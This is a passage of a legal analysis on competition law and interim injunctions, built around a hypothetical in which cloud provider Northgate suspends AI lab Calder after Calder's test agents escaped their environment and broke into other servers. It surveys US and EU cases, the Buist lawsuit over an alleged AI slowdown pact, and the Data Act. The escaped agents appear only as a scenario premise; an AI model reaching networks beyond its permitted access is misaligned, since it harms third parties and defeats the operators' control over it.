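In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs claiming a conspiracy must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just behaviour that would fit one. Congress had opened local telephone markets to competition in 1996, but the big regional companies stayed out of each other's territories. Subscribers sued, alleging that the companies had agreed to do so. Their complaint quoted the head of one company, who had said that entering a neighbour's territory might make a quick dollar but would not be right. The Court dismissed the complaint by seven votes to two, reasoning that the former monopolists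 had reasons of their own to stay out. A claim like Parler's in 2021, that AWS had conspired with Twitter against it, also needs facts that suggest an agreement.

Courts look for contacts between the companies shortly before they acted, and for behaviour that would make little commercial sense unless the others did the same. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors demanding the same restrictions on rival cinemas, and each letter named all eight. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court held that this was enough to infer an agreement, even without proof that the distributors had spoken to each other.

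A shortage of chips would make Calder's case harder to prove. If every large cluster has a waiting list, a provider loses little by turning away a troublesome customer, so three refusals in a week are easy to explain without an agreement between the providers. A judge will expect an explanation if two of the three providers have idle clusters and still refuse $100 million a month.

### Warnings, published criteria and recommendations

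Providers can cooperate in several useful ways without agreeing to refuse any customer. The competition-law risk depends on whether each provider remains free to supply Calder.

**A shared warning.** In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), cement makers had told each other which contractors ordered more cement than a job needed, to profit if the price rose, and which customers had overdue accounts. The Supreme Court found nothing unlawful, because the cement makers had not agreed how to treat those customers. An appeals court took a similar view in *Burtch v. Milberg Factors* (2011). Finance companies had discussed the credit of Factory 2-U, a clothing chain that went bankrupt, but had changed its credit at different times and in different ways.

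Northgate can therefore probably send the other providers its logs of the break-in. It should leave out Calder's prices and plans and, above all, any suggestion of what the others should do. Writing "Agents from this customer reached these servers by this route" would warn them, but adding "We have suspended Calder and hope you will too" would invite them to join a boycott. The Federal Trade Commission has treated invitations to collude as violations of the Federal Trade Commission Act even when nobody accepted them.

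**Common criteria.** Providers can also publish a standard for customers that test agents, such as requiring tests to run on a network with no route to the internet. This is fairly safe if the standard concerns security, applies to the providers' own labs, and lets each provider decide how to respond to a customer that fails. It is riskier if they write the standard after Calder's incident and only Calder fails it.

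In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a private fire-safety association considered allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model code. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by four votes. Allied Tube, one of those makers, argued that it was only trying to influence laws based on the code, but the Supreme Court refused it antitrust immunity. The Court accepted that private safety standards can help competition if the procedure keeps people with a financial interest from biasing the result. Northgate's model team therefore should not write the rule in an AI standard that determines whether Calder can train.

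*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) is the closest American precedent for a safety boycott by suppliers. The American Gas Association tested gas appliances and gave a seal of approval to those it considered safe and useful. It twice refused the seal to Radiant's ceramic burner, and gas companies in the association would not supply gas for burners that lacked the seal. Radiant alleged that its burner was at least as safe as approved ones and that the tests followed no objective standard. The Supreme Court held that these allegations, if true, described a per se violation.

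*Northwest* has since made it harder to show that a boycott is per se illegal, and Radiant still had to prove its allegations. Even so, the gas companies made a mistake by tying supply to the test results. A cloud provider remains free to disagree with results that a body only publishes. If the body's members must refuse anyone who fails, it has organised a boycott, and whether it acted fairly becomes a question for a jury.

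### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their models more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result.

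The alleged agreement developed through public statements. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint treats the essay as an offer and a response to it as acceptance. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. A day later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also allege the coordination began months before the essay.

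The complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's remark that some conversations would need a government waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. As Stan points out, the complaint doesn't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs have little need to allege this after *Trial Lawyers*. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

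The four companies had not commented when Huamani wrote, and no ruling on the complaint is publicly known. They will probably deny that they agreed to anything. Welcoming an essay is not the same as promising to delay a model, and weeks of talks between labs may have concerned test methods or security. The companies could also rely on a doctrine that protects them when they jointly ask the government for new laws. The plaintiffs seem to have expected this, because they say they do not object to the companies seeking regulation or an exemption.

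The complaint alleges more than parallel conduct, as *Twombly* requires. It describes a public invitation, prompt replies and private talks that OpenAI has confirmed. These allegations may be enough for the plaintiffs to obtain the companies' messages, but they are stronger evidence of an agreement to talk about safety than of an agreement on speed.

The subscribers may find it harder still to prove a loss. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and slower progress makes the service worth 10% less. Each subscriber loses $2 a month, so 20 million subscribers lose $40 million a month, or $120 million after tripling. No one has a good way to establish the 10%, because it depends on models that the companies did not build. Consumers also lost a similarly indirect antitrust claim about AI and cloud computing. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that ChatGPT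 users accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. The judge refused to send the case to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim.

Calder's dispute with the three providers would differ from *Buist* in almost every respect that affects the outcome. The subscribers in *Buist* allege that labs making up nearly the whole frontier of the industry agreed to limit their own output. If they can prove it, such an agreement among competitors is a classic antitrust violation, and the harm to competition is plain. Calder would allege that its suppliers shut it out while its rivals carried on. It could show its own loss fairly easily from its contracts and the cost of moving. But customers could still choose from several leading models, so harm to competition would be harder to show unless the court applied the per se rule.

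An injunction would also do less for Calder than for the subscribers. Ending the labs' agreement would restore competition between the labs, but if a court ended the providers' agreement, each provider could still refuse Calder on its own unless the court also ordered someone to supply the chips.

### The request for an exemption

In his essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between the labs or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported for Semafor that senators had already secured a similar narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. According to the *Buist* complaint, Congress has enacted no such exemption.

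The Trump administration criticized AI companies for asking Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By "moat-digging", it seems to have meant that the companies were trying to keep smaller competitors out. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has doubted the sincerity of companies that want both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Republican senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), who are critics of big companies, call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they also propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime.

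Wanting both rules and an exemption is consistent, since companies may need to talk before Congress has written the rules. But the critics are right that the companies asking for an exemption would profit from weaker competition, and a broad exemption would cover agreements that have little to do with safety. A narrow waiver for conversations between labs would be easier to defend. It wouldn't help Northgate, because it would cover conversations, not a refusal by three cloud providers to serve a customer.

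Most specialists also oppose an exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked unnamed antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow AI down should receive special protection. Most thought existing law could deal with it but wanted guidance from the agencies. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing the engineers' case, objected to letting officials weigh lost competition against safety at all. A third thought the big developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public, and that the answer was to regulate in advance. The Chamber gave no numbers, so these answers are a sample of opinion rather than a survey.

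Writers on AI safety noticed the problem before the labs did. In a 2021 article, also called *AI & Antitrust*, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined proposals for cooperation under EU law, including the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to building human-level AI and to help it instead. They thought such cooperation could conflict with competition law, but that companies could often design it to reduce the conflict. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed *Coordinated Pausing*, under which a lab whose model failed a safety test would pause and notify the others, which would pause similar work. They considered versions ranging from voluntary pauses to legal duties, and named antitrust as one of the main obstacles.

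### Existing routes to lawful cooperation

Law360's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. That is true of research, testing and warnings, but much less so of a joint refusal.

Companies can describe a plan to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The Federal Trade Commission issues similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter makes a government case unlikely, but Calder could still sue for triple damages, which is the larger threat. Several experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce recommended this route, and one asked for prompt replies. Providers facing escaped agents cannot wait months, so they would need to get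 their warning system reviewed before an incident.

Three US statutes offer more protection:

- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees the rule of reason for joint research and, once the partners have notified the government, limits damages to the actual loss. Congress extended similar protection to standards organisations in 2004, though not to the companies that take part in them.
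- The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies that exchange information about cyber threats. It expressly does not permit boycotts. The Act first expired in September 2025 and has since depended on short extensions, so a provider should check that it is in force.
- The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors for national defence. A company that follows the agreement has a defence to an antitrust claim.

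Only the last of these could plausibly cover a joint refusal to serve Calder. It requires government supervision and a finding by the attorney general that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. During the pandemic, officials held the first public meeting on a medical supplies agreement in May 2020, and the agreement took effect in August. An agreement prepared in advance could work faster, but only if the government wanted one.

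### Article 101 and the Slovak banks

Besides agreements, Article 101 covers decisions by industry associations and "concerted practices", in which companies cooperate in practice instead of facing the risks of competition. A company can infringe it by staying silent. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The Court of Justice held that agencies which knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting. If Northgate invites other European providers to refuse to supply Calder, those providers should reply in writing that they will decide for themselves.

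Some agreements restrict competition "by object", which means an authority need not prove their effects. In *Slovenská sporiteľňa* (2013), three Slovak banks had agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a Czech currency-exchange company, and to open no new ones. Akcenta needed accounts to do business and was taking customers from the banks. One of the banks argued that Akcenta had no licence to operate in Slovakia. The Court of Justice held that this made no difference, because public authorities were responsible for enforcing the licensing law and the banks could have complained to them.

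This case resembles *Hilti*, but with an agreement in place of a dominant firm, and it is very bad for the providers in variation (c). Three suppliers refused to deal with a competitor that they said was breaking the law, and they lost without anyone having to decide whether it was. The providers could argue that they acted to keep intruders out of their own networks, which might explain why each blocked Calder's agents, but not why they needed a promise from the others.

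An agreement that falls under Article 101 is still lawful if it meets the four conditions in Article 101(3). It must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain only indispensable restrictions, and not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. Since 2004, companies have had to assess this for themselves, though the Commission may give informal guidance on new questions.

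In 1999, for example, the Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models. It estimated that the benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. A common security standard for AI tests might be allowed for a similar reason, since cloud customers would suffer fewer break-ins. A joint refusal to serve one named lab would usually fail the indispensability test, because the providers could instead warn each other, apply the standard separately and report the lab to the authorities.

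### What this means for variation (c)

Suppose that Northgate's two partners have 30% and 20% of the rented computing power for frontier training. With Northgate's 25%, the three have 75%. Northgate alone was too small for a monopolisation claim, but the group easily has the market power that *Northwest* describes, and the boycott denies Calder something it needs. Calder would ask the court to apply the per se rule. The providers' reply would depend on their reason for refusing. A court might find it plausible that a joint shutdown for a few days protected connected networks, and would then apply the rule of reason. It should give much less weight to a shared opinion that Calder's finished model would be dangerous.

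The boycott is easier to defend if suppliers in the other 25% of the market have free clusters, but then Calder can move its run and the boycott fails. The three providers can stop the run only if the remaining suppliers are full or also refuse. In either case, they are depriving Calder of capacity it can't replace, which makes the boycott harder to defend.

| What the providers do | Risk in the US | Risk in the EU |
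|---|---|---|
| Each reads public evidence and refuses Calder for its own reasons | Low under Section 1 | Low under Article 101 |
| Northgate sends the others its security logs, with no request | Low | Fairly low, if the logs contain nothing commercially sensitive |
| All three adopt a published security standard and apply it separately | Fairly low | Fairly low, if outsiders can see and meet the standard |
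| An industry body tells its members to refuse Calder | High | High |
| The three promise each other to refuse Calder | High, with possible per se treatment | Very high |
| A valid government order requires all three to refuse | Low while it lasts | Low while it lasts |

Northgate's safest private course is to suspend Calder on its own, send a factual warning and report the incident to the authorities. The other providers should each let their own security staff decide whether to accept Calder, record the reasons, and tell Calder what it would have to fix to become a customer. If a provider decides to take Calder on, Northgate must not press it to reconsider. A public authority can still intervene, but Northgate has to accept that the run may continue on another provider's machines.

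## Court and regulator orders to restore service

Competition cases last much longer than training runs. Innovative Health got its verdict nine years after Biosense changed its policy, and the European Commission took almost seven years to decide that Google had unlawfully favoured its own shopping service. Calder had four weeks of training left when Northgate stopped its machines, so it would ask for interim relief, a temporary order that restores service while the case is pending. The model will be finished or obsolete by the final judgment, so the temporary order may settle the dispute in practice. Calder would probably not get its run restarted in the first week, but it has a fair chance of getting its checkpoints back.

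### The American test

American courts call the temporary order a preliminary injunction. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), Calder would have to show four things:

- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot put right, if the court does nothing;
- the balance of hardships between the two companies favours it;
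- the order would serve the public interest.

The Ninth Circuit is slightly more generous to plaintiffs. If the hardships tip sharply towards the plaintiff, it accepts "serious questions" about the merits in place of a likely victory, although the plaintiff must still meet the other two requirements. The court is stricter about orders that make a defendant do something new. Northgate would say that an order to restart the cluster does this, and Calder would answer that the cluster was running until that afternoon. Calder would normally also have to post a bond to compensate Northgate if the order turned out to be a mistake.

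Courts sometimes order a company to restore access. In 2017 a judge in San Francisco ordered LinkedIn to stop blocking hiQ Labs, a startup whose entire business was analysing public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in 2019 because hiQ had raised serious questions about whether LinkedIn had interfered with its contracts, the kind of claim Subspace brought against AWS. In 2022 a judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, but by then the order had protected hiQ for about five years.

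### Parler's suspension

The closest precedent for a cloud provider cutting off a customer over safety is Judge Barbara Rothstein's order in *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services, Inc.* (2021). Parler, a social network that described itself as a conservative competitor to Twitter, had rented its servers from AWS since 2018. It claimed 15 million accounts and tried to remove as few posts as possible. AWS said it had repeatedly warned Parler about posts that encouraged violence in the weeks before the cutoff. Parler said AWS had seemed keen to expand the relationship.

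On January 6, 2021, supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol. Installations of Parler then rose by 355%, and Parler admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. On Saturday, January 9, AWS wrote that Parler "poses a very real risk to public safety" and that it would suspend the account at 11:59 p.m. the next day. Parler went offline overnight and sued on Monday morning. Judge Rothstein heard the case by video that Thursday and refused the injunction on January 21, ten days after Parler sued.

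Parler made three claims. The first was that AWS had conspired with Twitter, in breach of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Its only real argument was that Twitter's users behaved the same way and AWS had left Twitter alone, so AWS's stated reason for cutting off Parler had to be a pretext. But AWS did not yet host Twitter's feed. The two companies had announced a hosting agreement in December 2020, but an AWS executive swore that the service had not started and that AWS had never discussed Parler with Twitter. Parler had no evidence of a conspiracy.

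Parler's second claim, for breach of contract, relied on a clause that gave a customer 30 days to fix a material breach. But the next clause let AWS terminate immediately if it had the right to suspend, which it had whenever a customer broke the agreement. Parler never denied that some of its users' posts broke the agreement. AWS's right to terminate also weakened the third claim, for interference with Parler's business, because under Washington law a company does not interfere improperly when it exercises its legal rights in good faith.

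Rothstein could have stopped there, since a plaintiff that is unlikely to win cannot normally get an injunction. She went on because of the gravity of the case. Parler said it faced "extinction", and she accepted that the threat of going out of business can be irreparable harm. But Parler had to show that this was likely, and AWS disputed it. Parler had also admitted that damages could compensate for much of its loss. She made no finding on the point. (Parler came back in mid-February on another company's servers, after about five weeks offline.)

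The judge was much firmer on the public interest. Parler said it was building a better moderation system. She answered that the system did not exist yet, so an order to restore service would bring back the same posts, two weeks after a riot had shown what such posts could lead to.

The order helps Northgate less than it first seems to. AWS had no social network of its own, so it resembles Northgate in variation (a), and the judge had little reason to suspect it of removing a rival. Parler also conceded the breach, whereas Calder could concede that its agents escaped and still deny that the training run posed any risk. Rothstein ruled before either side had seen the other's documents, and she did not dismiss the underlying claims.

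### The EU test and its history

Under Article 8(1) of Regulation 1/2003, the Commission may order interim measures if it finds an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent need to act because of a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The main difference from American law is that the harm must be to competition. An American judge would look first at the harm to Calder, whereas the Commission would count that harm only if it weakened competition in the market for AI models. Calder also has no right to an order. It can complain to the Commission, which decides whether to act.

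The Commission has rarely used the power, partly because an earlier attempt failed. IMS Health sold data on medicine sales in Germany, arranged by a map of small districts that the industry had come to rely on. In 2001 the Commission ordered it to license the map to its competitors. The EU court suspended the order within months because it seriously doubted the Commission's legal assessment and did not think the harm was irreparable, according to the law firm Steptoe. The Commission eventually withdrew the order. Its first order under the 2003 regulation came in 2019, when it made the chipmaker Broadcom stop enforcing exclusivity terms, and its second concerned WhatsApp.

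### Meta's ban on rival AI assistants

WhatsApp has an interface that businesses such as travel agents can use to exchange messages with customers. AI companies also used it to offer ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia inside WhatsApp. On October 15, 2025, Meta changed the terms to exclude providers of general-purpose AI assistants, but kept its own assistant, Meta AI, on WhatsApp. The AGCM noted that the ban applied immediately to new providers and from January 15, 2026 to those already on WhatsApp.

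Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, acted first. According to its *A576* (2025), it added the new terms on November 25 to an existing investigation into how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp, and a month later, on December 24, it ordered Meta to suspend them in Italy. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance* reports that the authority justified the urgency partly by citing "unrepeatable" opportunities to train AI models at that moment. The authority was referring to what assistants learn from their users, but Calder could make much the same argument about a training run.

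Meta complied in Italy by readmitting rival chatbots for a fee, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law*. In January 2026, Brazil's competition authority also issued an order, but a federal court soon suspended it.

The Commission opened its own case on December 4, 2025, and told Meta in February that it intended to impose interim measures. On March 4 Meta extended the paid readmission to the rest of Europe. In April the Commission objected to the fee as well, and in May Meta offered a month of free access, as Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reports. On June 9, 2026, the Commission still ordered Meta to restore the terms that had applied before October 15, including free access, within five working days.

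According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta appeared at first sight to have been dominant in consumer messaging apps across the European Economic Area since at least January 2023. The fee had the same practical effect as the ban. Meta risks fines and daily penalties on the usual EU scale if it disobeys the order. The order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation, or until June 2029 at the latest (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*).

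### Necessity, strain and the fee

The Commission published the full decision on October 20. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, it had rejected Meta's arguments that AI companies did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified excluding them, and that the fees had restored meaningful access.

The argument about need has some factual support, since ChatGPT has its own app and website and reached a vast audience without WhatsApp. But the European Commission treated the ban as a refusal of access to infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties". After *Android Auto*, a competitor shut out of such infrastructure does not have to prove that the infrastructure is indispensable. Steptoe agrees that withdrawing access is easier to condemn than refusing it for the first time, yet expects the final decision to depend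 on whether WhatsApp is indispensable. That expectation is hard to reconcile with *Android Auto* or the Commission's new guidelines. If the Commission's reading is upheld, Northgate could not defeat a request for interim measures merely by pointing to other clouds.

Meta's technical defence is the closest thing in the case to a safety reason. A spokesperson said that AI chatbots "put a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support", according to *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (Reuters, 2025). The Italian authority found that chatbot messages made up less than 1% of the traffic and that OpenAI had offered to contribute to Meta's costs but received no answer, according to *WhatsApp ordered by Italy to suspend ban on AI chatbots* (Ferrari, Hirst and Crofts, 2025). Meta's later offer to readmit the chatbots for a fee further weakened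 the defence, because if a fee could pay for extra servers, Meta could have discussed one with OpenAI before banning it. Ribera said that Meta had given no convincing justification.

Northgate should expect the same treatment. An authority that has to decide quickly will look for one or two numbers that confirm or undermine the stated reason for the cutoff, and will notice if the customer offered a milder solution and got no reply.

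Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a product that ordinary European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The complaint is reasonable about OpenAI but less persuasive about small rivals, and Meta had itself chosen to let AI companies in free until October 2025. Meta could also object that three years is a long time for a temporary order. If it eventually wins, it will have no bond to recover the lost fees from, because the regulation does not require complainants to post one.

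Meta appealed the WhatsApp order to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. An appeal does not automatically suspend the order, so Meta has to obey it unless the court suspends it, as it did with the order against IMS Health. No court ruling on the WhatsApp order is publicly known.

### The two cases beside Calder's

| | Parler and AWS | AI assistants and WhatsApp | Calder and Northgate |
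|---|---|---|---|
| Market power | Parler put AWS at a third of the world cloud market, but made no monopoly claim | Meta dominant at first sight | Northgate has 25% of rented computing power for frontier training |
| Rivalry with the customer | None, though AWS had agreed to host Parler's rival | Meta AI competes directly | Northgate's models compete directly |
| Reason given | Posts that encouraged violence | Strain on Meta's systems | Escaped agents |
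| Support for the reason | Parler did not deny the posts | Chatbots sent under 1% of messages | Logs of the break-in |
| Public interest | Against restoring service | In favour of restoring access | Safety and competition pull in opposite directions |
| Result | Refused after ten days | Ordered six months after the case opened | |

The two decisions differ in almost every row of the table, so neither proves which factor mattered most. Northgate competes with its customer, as Meta did, but it can point to a real incident, as AWS could, and its market share is closer to AWS's. On balance, Northgate is in a better position than Meta, at least at first, because Meta had no answer on market power and explained its reasons poorly.

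Neither decision deals with the hardest version of Calder's case, in which a dominant provider cuts off a rival for a good reason. The WhatsApp order shows that the Commission will act quickly against a dominant firm with a weak reason, but it gives little guidance on what the Commission would do if restoring access might endanger outsiders. At minimum, the Commission would have to ask whether an order to restore access was proportionate, and it could attach conditions.

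### Is lost training time irreparable?

Calder, the AI developer, has a good argument that damages would not adequately compensate it for losing service. Money cannot restore three months of lost time in a market where a leading model may be overtaken within a year. Customers who choose another lab's model build their software around it and may not return, and researchers may leave. An unfinished model is also hard to price. That would hurt Calder in a claim for damages, but it helps here because a court is more willing to grant an injunction when it cannot put a price on the harm.

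Northgate has two replies. The first is that damages can compensate Calder, because if Calder has its checkpoints, it can resume elsewhere and recover its losses from Northgate. Calder's own lawsuit would support this argument, since demanding $500 million in lost profit suggests that Calder can measure the harm. Parler made the same mistake when it admitted that damages would cover much of its loss. Calder should claim damages only for the items it can measure, such as wasted rent and the cost of moving, and explain separately why its lost market position cannot be measured.

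The second reply is that Calder brought the harm on itself. In October 2020 a judge refused to make Apple restore *Fortnite* to its App Store, because Epic Games had deliberately broken Apple's rules and could end its own hardship by following them. Calder did not let its agents escape on purpose, but a judge will have little sympathy if it refuses to repair its test environment when doing so could get the run restarted within days.

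Whether Calder's harm is irreparable therefore depends mostly on how much time it loses. A one-week suspension is expensive and annoying. A termination in which Calder also loses its checkpoints would set it back about five months. If Calder has only one model in development, that delay might threaten the company's survival, which courts recognise as irreparable harm.

Under the EU test, Calder would have to go further and show irreparable harm to competition. The WhatsApp ban excluded every rival assistant from a channel that reaches a large part of Europe's population, in a market where small companies could still challenge big ones. Northgate's cutoff, by contrast, delays one lab, and customers could still buy from several others. The Commission would therefore probably find no urgent need to act unless Calder was an unusually important competitor, such as the only one offering a much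 cheaper model.

### How a judge can weigh a danger that only experts understand

Rothstein could read Parler's posts without an expert. With some help from a witness, a judge can also follow logs showing that Calder's agents entered another company's servers. A forecast of what the finished model might do is harder for a judge to assess, because engineers disagree about such forecasts, and those who work for Northgate and Calder will side with their employers.

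*Winter* involved a technical dispute over the US Navy's use of sonar in training off California, which environmental groups wanted to restrict because sonar may injure whales. The Supreme Court sided with the Navy, relying heavily on senior officers' judgement of what their crews needed to practise. Northgate might ask for similar deference to its security staff, but its claim would be weak because the officers were public officials responsible for national defence, while Northgate is a private company that profits if Calder fails. An official finding would deserve much more weight, whichever company it favoured.

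In 1986 Judge Posner suggested a way to set out the choice. A court should grant the injunction if

P × H₁ > (1 − P) × H₂

where P is the chance that the plaintiff will win, H₁ is the harm the plaintiff suffers if the court wrongly refuses the order, and H₂ is the harm the defendant suffers if the court wrongly grants it. A court can add harm to the public on either side. Suppose Calder has a 30% chance of winning and would lose $300 million without the order. The left side is $90 million, so the judge should refuse if a wrongly granted order would do more than about $129 million of harm.

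If Northgate fears a disaster costing trillions of dollars, the right side of the formula depends on a tiny probability that nobody can estimate accurately. The same difficulty arises in judging whether a cutoff is proportionate. The formula is still useful because it shows that a judge who takes the disaster seriously at all will nearly always refuse a full restart, and that a provider could win every such case just by naming a large enough disaster. A sensible judge would therefore ask for evidence linking this run to this danger before giving the danger any weight. The escape is such evidence for the risk of more break-ins, but it is much weaker evidence for a risk involving weapons.

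American judges can appoint an independent expert of their own, though finding one who works for neither side's partners or competitors could take longer than the remaining four weeks of training. Judges can also avoid the all-or-nothing choice. In the *Fortnite* case, the judge left the game out of the App Store but stopped Apple from cutting off Epic's tools for other game developers. For Calder, a judge could do this in stages:

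1. On the first day, order Northgate to preserve Calder's checkpoints and not to give the cluster to anyone else, with Calder paying the rent meanwhile.
2. Within a few days, order Northgate to let Calder copy its data, unless Northgate shows that the model itself is the danger.
3. Once an independent assessor confirms the repairs, order Northgate to restart the run with outside connections blocked and agent tests forbidden.

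The first stage burdens Northgate very little, so Calder could get it even with a fairly weak case. It also prevents the worst outcome for Calder, in which Northgate deletes the data or rents out the chips before any ruling. The third stage answers the objection that defeated Parler, which asked for its service back before it had fixed the problem. Northgate would still have an arguable objection, since its engineers would have to run a machine they considered unsafe. The judge could let them stop it again if the agents escaped a second time, provided they told the court the same day.

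### Where Calder should ask

In the United States, Calder's monopolisation claim is too weak to support an injunction, because Northgate has only 25% of the relevant computing power. Calder would do better to rely on the contract and on interference with its business. The contract claim is weak on the first day, when Northgate can easily argue that it reasonably saw a security risk. The claim raises a serious question once Calder has made the repairs and Northgate still refuses to restore service.

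The Commission is an unpromising choice for Calder because Northgate is probably not dominant and the procedure is slow. Even the WhatsApp procedure, quick by EU standards, took six months from the opening of the case, while Calder could have moved to another cloud and finished its model in about four. Norton Rose Fulbright reported in February 2026 that the Commission was preparing to reform Regulation 1/2003, which might shorten the procedure but would probably not make the test much easier to meet. The Commission can also order interim measures under the Digital Markets Act, but only against an apparent breach of one of the Act's listed duties, as Steptoe points out. None of those duties would require a cloud gatekeeper to keep Calder as a customer.

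National courts are faster. A German civil court can grant a temporary injunction within days, and Calder could base its application on Section 20, which does not require dominance. But German judges are reluctant to order a company to perform a contract before trial, and they usually want evidence that the applicant's survival is at stake. A French judge can order the parties to continue a relationship temporarily if one of them has ended it abruptly. Northgate would use the logs in its defence in both courts, so Calder's chances there would also improve greatly once it had repaired its test environment.

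In variation (a), Northgate would not be removing a rival, so the case is close to Parler's. Calder would find it difficult to get an order for a restart, but it could still ask for its checkpoints. In variation (b), Northgate has a comparable run of its own, so it would be awkward for Northgate to argue that the public interest requires training to stop. A judge might ask whether Northgate would accept for its own cluster the conditions it wants for Calder's.

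Variation (c) gives Calder its best chance of an early order. The merits would be easier to show because Calder would not have to prove market power, and irreparable harm would be easier to show because a refusal by suppliers with 75% of the computing power could leave it with no alternative. But Calder would need evidence of the agreement in the first few days, before it could demand the providers' messages. Parler lost its conspiracy claim because it lacked such evidence. If Calder had it, a judge could forbid the three providers to coordinate and leave each free to decide alone.

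In variation (d), Calder was leaving anyway, so it needs a much narrower order, one that gives it access to its data and perhaps enough working machines to complete the move. A judge could grant that without deciding whether the finished model is dangerous, unless Northgate argued that moving the model was itself dangerous.

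## The EU right to switch cloud provider, and whether it limits termination by the provider

The EU Data Act (*Regulation (EU) 2023/2854*, 2023) gives customers the right to switch cloud provider. Its articles on switching contain no general ban on termination by the provider, so Northgate can end Calder's contract without breaching them if the contract and national law allow it. But the Act does restrict what a provider may do to a customer that has already asked to leave, and it can make some one-sided contract terms unenforceable.

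### The switching process, step by step

Article 23 forbids providers to put commercial, technical, contractual or organisational obstacles in the way of a customer who wants to leave. Article 25 lists the clauses that every cloud contract must contain. For Calder, the process would run as follows:

1. Calder tells Northgate that it wants to switch. The contract may require notice, but no more than two months.
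2. A transition of up to 30 days begins when the notice period ends. The contract stays in force while Calder moves its data, and Northgate must help.
3. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, Northgate must say so within 14 working days of the request and justify it. It can then set a longer transition of up to seven months. Calder may also extend the transition once, for as long as it thinks appropriate.
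4. After the transition, Calder has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data.
5. The contract ends when the switch succeeds. Northgate must erase Calder's data once the retrieval period is over.

An ordinary switch therefore takes up to about four months from notice to the end of retrieval. The maximum is less clear if Northgate needs more time. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions Data Act* (2026), the transition can last seven months, so the total would be about ten months. The Commission's draft standard clauses count the seven months from the customer's notice, so the total would be about eight. The Act's wording fits the longer reading better, but neither document binds a court.

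### No general ban on termination by the provider

Every step in this process follows from a request by the customer, and the preamble describes switching as "a customer-driven operation". The preamble also says that, unless the Act provides otherwise, it does not affect national contract law, including the consequences of ending a contract. It adds that existing rights to terminate should not be affected. Calder could point out that the preamble's examples of such rights come from data protection and consumer law, which mainly protect individuals, not suppliers. But the sentence on termination rights is general, and no article removes a supplier's right to terminate. A customer that wants protection from sudden termination has to rely on other law, such as the French notice rule.

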